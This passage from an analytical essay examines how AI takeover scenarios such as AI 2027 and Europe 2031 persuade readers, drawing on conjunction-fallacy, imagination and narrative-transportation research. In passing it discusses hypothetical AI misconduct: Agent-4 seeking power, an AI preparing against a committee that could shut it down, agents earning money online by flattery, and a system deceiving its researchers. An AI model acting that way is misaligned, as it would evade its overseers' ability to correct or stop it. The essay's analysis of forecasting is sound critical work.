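Telling the story through a witness also distorts it. Readers see mostly what she can see, and her colleagues have to be slow so that she can be frustrated. In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026), Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe said it was unfair to portray EU policymakers as out of touch with AI. The story also compresses again, using a few capitals to represent 27 countries. Orlowski, in *Running the Wrong Race*, objects that almost all the meaningful action takes place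 in Paris, Berlin and Brussels, and points out that Estonia has experience of digital government and that the Nordic countries are strong in energy.

Caroline gets to speak to a leader, but the story of the freight company that drifted into using an unsafe system could follow a more ordinary witness, such as a loader at the second warehouse. One spring she notices that the inspection sheets arrive already filled in. She mentions it to her supervisor, who shows her an exemption form. By autumn she has stopped checking the brakes on the trolleys because they are already marked as checked on the sheet. She never meets the person who adopted the system, and there may be no such person.

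Her story sets the change in a particular place and season without inventing a cause. But she can't see the large customer's impatience, or know that the reviewer left and nobody replaced him. A writer who keeps to her point of view has to explain these things some other way, or readers will know how the drift felt but not why it happened.

### Witnesses, committees and essays

Kim Stanley Robinson deals with that difficulty in *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), a novel about climate change, by moving among many characters and narrators. The novel opens with Frank May, an aid worker in an Indian town where a heat wave kills almost everyone around him. Mary Murphy, who runs a small international agency in Zurich, spends much of the book in meetings, many of them to persuade central bankers to pay people for keeping carbon out of the air. Unnamed refugees and workers narrate some short chapters,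 and other chapters are meeting notes or brief essays on subjects such as how economists value the future.

Each form supplies something another leaves out. Frank's story can show what the heat does to a town, but it can't explain why governments allowed it. An essay can explain an interest rate, though it won't make anybody grieve. The committee scenes contain real decisions, but no single one saves the world, and engineers, saboteurs and farmers matter as well as Mary's bankers. Tufekci would call this sociological storytelling because institutions shape what the characters can do.

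Robinson has more than 500 pages for all this, and an 18,000-word scenario couldn't fit half of it. A writer also can't control which part readers take away. Gizmodo mentions that Robinson reportedly regretted seeming to endorse cryptocurrency as part of the solution.

### How far they spread

*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). About two weeks later, Schaefer reported that it had gone viral on social media and was being widely discussed in Brussels technology circles. Members of the European Parliament had read it, and it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany, according to the Guardian, which Gizmodo cites. It also inspired a parody, *Brussels 2031*, which counts the cookie banners that Europeans have clicked since the reader opened the page.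 These are signs that the scenario drew attention, which is a much smaller effect than changing a law or budget.

| Piece | Named people | Decisive moment | Causes shown | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Nobody who drives events | None, though failures may cascade | Goals that are easy to measure, AI that seeks influence | 437 points on LessWrong |
| Kulveit and others, 2025 | Nobody who drives events | None | Institutions that need people less | Discussion among AI safety researchers |
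| Critch, 2021 | Nobody who drives events | None | Pressure to produce more, faster | 271 points on LessWrong |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Nobody who drives events | None, and it stops before the ending | Year-by-year progress in AI | Helped to draw Alexander into *AI 2027* |
| Citrini Research, 2026 | None in its headings | The reader learns of the crisis at the start | Lost jobs, falling spending, linked investments | A market dip, a reply from Citadel Securities |
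| *Europe 2031*, 2026 | Caroline Dubois, Christian Vogt | Six leaders meet when every option is bad | Too little computing power, slow institutions | Read in the European Parliament, informal diplomatic talks |
| Robinson, 2020 | Frank May, Mary Murphy | Several, none of them final | Heat, finance, politics, sabotage | On Barack Obama's list of favourite books of 2020 |

The examples in this table contradict the strict claim that readers need a protagonist who makes decisions. *AI 2027* has a cast of characters who make decisions, and the American Vice President says he has read it. But *Europe 2031* spread with a heroine who decides almost nothing, and Citrini's essay spread with headings that mention nobody.

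The weaker claim that a wide audience needs someone or something to follow still holds. Readers of *Europe 2031* followed Caroline, and Citrini's readers followed their own investments. *Europe 2031* is poor evidence that readers will do without a decisive moment, because it leads them to expect one from the first page. Citrini's essay is better evidence, though its readers watched markets for a living and might have quickly lost interest in a slow process in which they had no money at stake.

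Luck and effort explain some of the difference too. By Schaefer's account, the American government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its Fable model two days after *Europe 2031* came out. The story had placed similar restrictions in 2029. The choice of narrator had nothing to do with that timing. *Europe 2031* also thanks a communications specialist whose help was "instrumental" in reaching its audience. Fame probably mattered less for Citrini, which Bloomberg calls a lesser-known firm, but its essay reached a market that was already nervous.

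Seven pieces are very few, and some are in the table because they spread. A dull chronicle that nobody read would get no newspaper coverage, so the table would probably miss it. Press coverage also doesn't show that a piece held its readers. A trader can sell after reading a headline, and plenty of people in Brussels must have discussed Caroline without finishing the 18,000-word piece about her.

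A news site could test the devices more directly by randomly assigning visitors one of three versions of the same five years: a memo with no people in it, a story about an official who only watches, or a story about a minister whose choice settles the outcome. The site would record where each visitor stopped reading and ask a week later what had caused the disaster. If the official's story held readers as well as the minister's did, and its readers remembered more of the background causes, a forecaster would need a reason other than readability to build a scenario around a vote.

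## Does added detail make a scenario less likely while making it feel more likely?

Every event that a writer adds to a scenario is one more thing that has to happen. An AI takeover that follows a 6–4 vote can't be more probable than an AI takeover, because every future that contains the first also contains the second. The general form is the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

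Whether or not two events influence each other, A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, and they are equally likely only if B is certain to accompany A. Added detail therefore never makes a scenario more likely, and nearly always makes it less likely. Experiments are needed to find out how likely the longer version feels, which seems to depend on what the writer adds.

### Eight lottery tickets

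Marcus applied this arithmetic to *AI 2027*. Its catastrophic ending depends on many conditions, including reliable AI agents, a workable form of neuralese, particular political choices, machines with particular motives, and people who don't fight back. Marcus supposed that eight such conditions were critical and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered almost ridiculously generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he concluded was far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

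Marcus assumed "for simplicity" that the conditions were independent, and that assumption is nearly the whole reason his figure is so small. Suppose there is a 6% chance that AI research speeds up enormously. If it does, each condition has an independent 80% chance of coming true, and if it doesn't, none of them does. Each condition's overall chance is still about 5%, as in Marcus's calculation, but the chance of all eight is about 1% (0.06 × 0.8^8), roughly 250 million times his figure.

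Some of the conditions are probably correlated. An AI good enough to help build Agent-2 would also help build Agent-3. But faster research wouldn't make a whistleblower more likely to come forward, so the political steps should get a smaller adjustment for correlation than the technical ones.

Marcus also writes that if one of the longshots arrives late, the whole timeline moves back. In that case, the product of his probabilities is the chance that everything happens on schedule, which could be tiny even if most of it happened eventually.

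A takeover could also come about through events that aren't in the story. If there were a thousand stories that ended in takeover, no two of which could both come true, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, any particular story would be very unlikely, but the chance that one of them came true would be 10%.

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such alternative in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He reviews the scenario month by month and disagrees with much of it. He expects several companies to be roughly level, China perhaps to be ahead by August 2027, and some AI agents to be loose on the internet, earning money by flattery and begging. In his most likely timeline, people mostly lose control in 2028. He still considers the catastrophic ending the only realistic one. He shares many of the team's assumptions, so his agreement isn't independent evidence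 for that ending, but it shows that someone can reject dozens of the story's details and still accept its conclusion.

The ending depends on other details. The hopeful ending happens only if Agent-4 waits for the vote, and Harms points out that an AI that had read *AI 2027* would know a committee might shut it down and would prepare for that.

Marcus's calculation is a good reason not to expect *AI 2027* to come true as written, which its authors don't expect either, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of takeover. Reassuring scenarios also require several things to go right at once, as Wack's team showed when it multiplied the chances of finding enough oil in every region. A reassuring AI scenario might need AI progress to slow, companies to behave well and regulators to keep up.

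### The likeliest story is an unusual one

Harms shares Lifland's concern that the story has too few strange events, and calls it "unrealistically smooth". People who plan a kitchen renovation one likely step at a time often finish late, because something unlikely usually happens along the way. His examples of unlikely events for AI include steep tariffs on chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal.

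Picking the most likely outcome at every step leads to an atypical story. Suppose that 20 surprises each have an independent 10% chance of happening before the end of 2027. Each surprise probably won't happen, so the most likely path contains none of them. That path has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, while a path with one particular surprise and no others has a probability of only 1.4%. A writer who has to choose a single path should therefore choose the one without surprises, even though there is an 88% chance that at least one happens. The most likely number of surprises is two, at 29%, but those two could be any of 190 pairs, and each pair has a probability of about 0.15% of being the only surprises that happen.

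If every surprise delays events by three months, the smooth story finishes on time, while the median future has two surprises and finishes six months late. Real surprises could also speed things up, but Harms thinks a hardware breakthrough, for example, couldn't save as much time as firm regulation or a collapse of civilisation could add. This is why his modal timeline ends in catastrophe around 2028, while his median story ends around 2030 or 2031.

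He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened.

The scenario's committee, like its dates, depends on events unfolding smoothly. Two surprises in the preceding year could easily change who sits on it or what it has to decide. A reader can reasonably expect that some group will have to choose between speed and caution under pressure, and still have little confidence that this meeting will happen as described.

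### A reason for the break with Moscow

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters obey the conjunction rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

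The second group was asked about the less likely event but gave it more than three times the probability. The invasion supplied a cause, and forecasters who saw only the outcome may not have thought of one.

Critics of such experiments sometimes reply that people misread the shorter statement as meaning a suspension without an invasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in an early essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one of the statements. He also asked his readers how many details their favourite futurists tack on to their predictions. The story of Sable, which he later wrote with Soares, contains many such details, but the two vouch only for its ending.

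We can't tell from the forecasters' estimates which group was wrong. The invasion story may have led the second group to estimate too high, or the first group may have thought too little about how relations might break down, making 0.14% too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. They also accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. Someone who gives a takeover story a 1% chance has to give takeover at least 1%, so a story can correct a reader who had dismissed the danger because they couldn't think of how it might happen.

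The effect was smaller when the cause was easy to guess. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and they gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices a probability of 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds less.

Adding a motive has much the same effect. In another of their experiments, 171 students read about a mild-mannered importer, previously convicted of smuggling, who was under police investigation. They ranked possible findings by likelihood. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee, and for the other half it was that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. Without the motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, and with it, 50% did. Yet the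 version with the motive is less likely, because he might have killed out of revenge or in self-defence. A motive seems to have this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and isn't obvious beforehand.

*AI 2027* supplies many motives of this sort. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", China begins an all-out AI programme after its General Secretary changes his mind. Harms distrusts stories in which a country wakes up because, he argues, individuals sometimes change their views suddenly but most societies do so gradually, and even a sudden cascade usually follows a gradual shift. A reader who accepts the General Secretary's change of mind will find the programme more believable, but a programme that begins for that reason is less probable than one that begins for any reason at all.

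However, extra detail makes a story feel more likely only when the details fit together or fit what readers already believe. Tversky and Kahneman also described a man called Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and lifeless. People thought it likely that Bill was bored by music, but less likely that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby, as the rule requires. When the researchers asked which was more likely, that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, 58% of students chose the second. When the man over 55 was a different person, so that age no longer explained the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake.

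Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply this research to scenarios about AI and national security. They warn that the more events a vivid scenario contains, the more likely it seems. That is too strong, because a story full of unrelated accidents could contain more events than *AI 2027* and convince fewer people. The danger comes mainly from the additions a good editor asks for, those that make the story more coherent.

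Tversky and Kahneman describe a further bias that bears on the choice between a villain's plan and a diffuse process. People who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underrate one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to work, has only a 35% chance of success, but a reader who follows it sees each step work as expected.

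Agent-4's route to power and Plan A, the governments' route to safety, are both plans of this kind, so readers may overestimate how likely they are. Readers may also underestimate the chance that a freight company ends up using an unsafe system, because any of a hundred small concessions could lead to it and none looks likely by itself.

### Easy to picture

A story can also make an event seem more likely just by helping people picture it, even if the story offers no new cause. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did.

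Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. Imagining a future evidently doesn't change every judgement about it, which is a reason for caution in applying this result to a reader's whole view of AI.

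In both experiments Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event. They made the same predictions as students who had only imagined it, so imagining it seems to have been enough. This doesn't contradict the Istanbul result, because Carroll's students had to think of their own explanations, probably obvious ones, whereas the forecasters were given a cause. Adding the invasion may also have made the break in relations easier to picture, so that experiment can't fully separate the effect of having a cause from the effect of picturing the event.

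Imagining an event can affect both what people expect and what they do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) summarises a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. In that study, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

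But Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when something is hard to imagine. If people struggle to imagine having a disease, the attempt can leave them thinking they are less likely to catch it.

This could put accounts of diffuse processes at a disadvantage. A close vote among ten people around a table is much easier to picture than an economy that gradually stops needing people, and a reader who can't picture the second might take that as a sign that it won't happen. This is a guess, because the disease study didn't involve social change. If it is correct, adding a vote may make a writer's scenario more credible to readers whether or not votes settle such matters.

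### Does it matter who Linda is?

The most famous character in this research is Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. When they offered the two statements as bets with a $10 prize, 56% still preferred the second, which was the worse bet.

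People made the error because the description of Linda fitted a feminist but not a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman left the description out and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly, even though the question still named a person.

Readers of a scenario may respond to a type in the same way. Someone who thinks of technology executives as reckless will probably find "the chief executive ordered more speed because he wanted to win" more believable than "the company sped up". The chief executive doesn't need a name for this to work. A name alone might add nothing, so the unnamed but suspicious President in *AI 2027* may be more persuasive than a President Smith about whom readers know nothing.

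Psychologists have studied the effect of names more directly in charity appeals. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading statistics on hunger in Africa. They called this the identifiable victim effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

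Even the original result would only weakly support including a president in a forecast. Small and her colleagues measured generosity, and someone can feel more sympathy for Rokia without thinking hunger is more common. Rokia is also a victim, whereas a character who casts the deciding vote is there to decide the outcome, so readers have to judge whether events would have gone differently without that person.

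Experts disagree about how easily history could have gone differently, for reasons that have little to do with how a story presents its characters. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) studied professional observers of world politics and found that those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course. Such observers will probably doubt that two votes could save humanity, however well the committee scene is written, while someone without a favourite theory may accept the idea too easily.

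### Lost in the story

These experiments used a sentence or two at a time, while a scenario can take an hour or more to read. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used complete stories. They use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, which combines attention, mental images and feeling, and in which readers partly lose touch with real-world facts.

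Their main text was "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a little girl called Katie who goes shopping with a college-age sibling and is stabbed to death by a psychiatric patient. Readers then rated 15 statements, such as that they had been mentally involved in the story and had wanted to know how it ended. Across experiments with 97, 274 and 258 participants, readers who were more absorbed held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its protagonists.

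In most of this work the researchers only measured how absorbed people were, so people who already held such beliefs may have found the story more absorbing. In the last experiment they used a different story and gave some readers instructions that reduced absorption. Those readers' beliefs moved less towards the story, which is better evidence that absorption changes minds.

Green and Brock suggest several reasons. Absorbed readers may argue less with what they read, the events may feel like personal experience, and strong feelings about the characters may give those characters' beliefs more weight. The second reason resembles Herman Kahn's argument, reported in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), that scenarios give planners "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent. Such experience could prepare an official well for an event but leave them with a poor sense of how often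 it would happen.

In a further experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. This is awkward for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues made their scenario concrete partly so that other people could find its mistakes. The scenes that attract more readers may also make each reader less likely to notice those mistakes.

Disclaimers may not help much either. Telling readers that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed they were or to the beliefs that went with that absorption. Labels such as "scenario" or "recommendation" aren't quite the same as "fiction", but putting one in the preface may not undo the effect of the story that follows.

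Readers absorbed in a story can still imagine alternatives. One of the 15 statements was about thinking of ways the story could have turned out differently, and Green and Brock note that readers of unhappy endings often think about what might have changed the outcome. *AI 2027* branches at the vote, so readers of its catastrophic ending will see the vote as the most likely place where the outcome could have changed. They may then give little thought to the failure to hire inspectors two years earlier.

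The size of these effects is limited evidence of how much a story changes a forecast. Green and Brock measured general beliefs, not whether a reader's probability for a takeover by 2030 had moved from 5% to 15%. The change may also fade. In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) describe stories as changing people "at least temporarily".

### Canada breaks up, on paper

Experts who work through many scenarios can end up judging all of them too likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years, asked some of them about the future of Canada around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Collins describes the exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1.0, as they should. They then considered more detailed branches, which combined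 separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. Their probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

A forecaster who gives AI takeover a 10% chance might then consider five separate routes to it. A 4% chance for each would seem modest, but together they would add up to 20%.

Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise they did worse, and their probabilities added up to 2.09. Even after adjusting the numbers to add up to one, they didn't return to their earlier estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the subject were the most vulnerable to this error. Hedgehogs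 avoided it because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

Caplan reports that the experts raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, both in the exercise on Canada and in a similar one on Japan's economy. Two cases are too few to show that such exercises usually reduce accuracy, since an event that deserved a higher probability can still fail to happen. But the totals of 158% and 209% are wrong regardless of what happened in Quebec, because they exceed 100%.

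Tetlock thought that vivid images and plausible plots made it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. The experts had to work through the branches themselves, not just read about them. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged a similar risk for people who write scenarios. Forecasters who know AI well and take many possibilities seriously are probably more like Tetlock's foxes than his hedgehogs.

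### Counting futures

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Most gave the second group the larger share, which is impossible because the first group includes the second. The researchers then varied the question and found that some changes in how people answer greatly reduce this mistake, known as the conjunction error.

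| Form of the question | Share of students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Counting seems to help because people can see that the smaller group is part of the larger one. Showing students a correct argument about Linda beside a wrong one worked less well, and 65% preferred the wrong one. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't measure how often people make the mistake in ordinary life.

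A reader could count futures in the same way, starting with 100 in which a company's researchers warn that its best system may be deceiving them. The reader might estimate that a joint committee exists within a month in 30 of them, that it votes on whether to keep using the system in 12 of those 30, and that a different vote would have changed the outcome in 4 of those 12. The reader can still find the committee scene gripping, but now also has to think about the 96 futures in which no such vote decides the outcome.

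Reading several contrasting scenarios can help too. Carroll's students moved towards whichever candidate they imagined, so a second story could weaken the effect of the first. Schoemaker's business students gave wider and probably better ranges after working with scenarios. But Tetlock's results suggest that such widening helps people who were too sure of one future and can harm those who already took many seriously. Montgomery and Nelson also note that decision-makers given several scenarios still often focus on just one.

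The scenarios also have to differ on the events a reader is too sure of. The second ending of *AI 2027* may keep a reader from becoming too sure of extinction, but it doesn't correct overconfidence about anything before the vote. It may even strengthen the impression that everything depends on the vote.

Planners have made this mistake before. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. A planner who read a dozen of them would have found little variety. Planning for surprise attacks also encouraged governments to keep missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

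Their own remedy is a "minimal rewrite" of the future, without heroic assumptions about technology or politics, among which they include the assumption that AI will soon improve beyond human control. That rule would exclude much padding, but it would also have excluded many of the developments in AI since 2020, and it favours the smoothness that Harms complains about.

Kokotajlo's notes on the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* may already offer a better source of variety. Harms encouraged him to compile statistics from them to show how the outcomes were distributed. Twenty-five games are a small sample, and players who share a set of rules will repeat some of the same errors. But if a note beside the vote gave the number of games in which a committee had settled the outcome, readers could enjoy the scene and still see how unusual it was.
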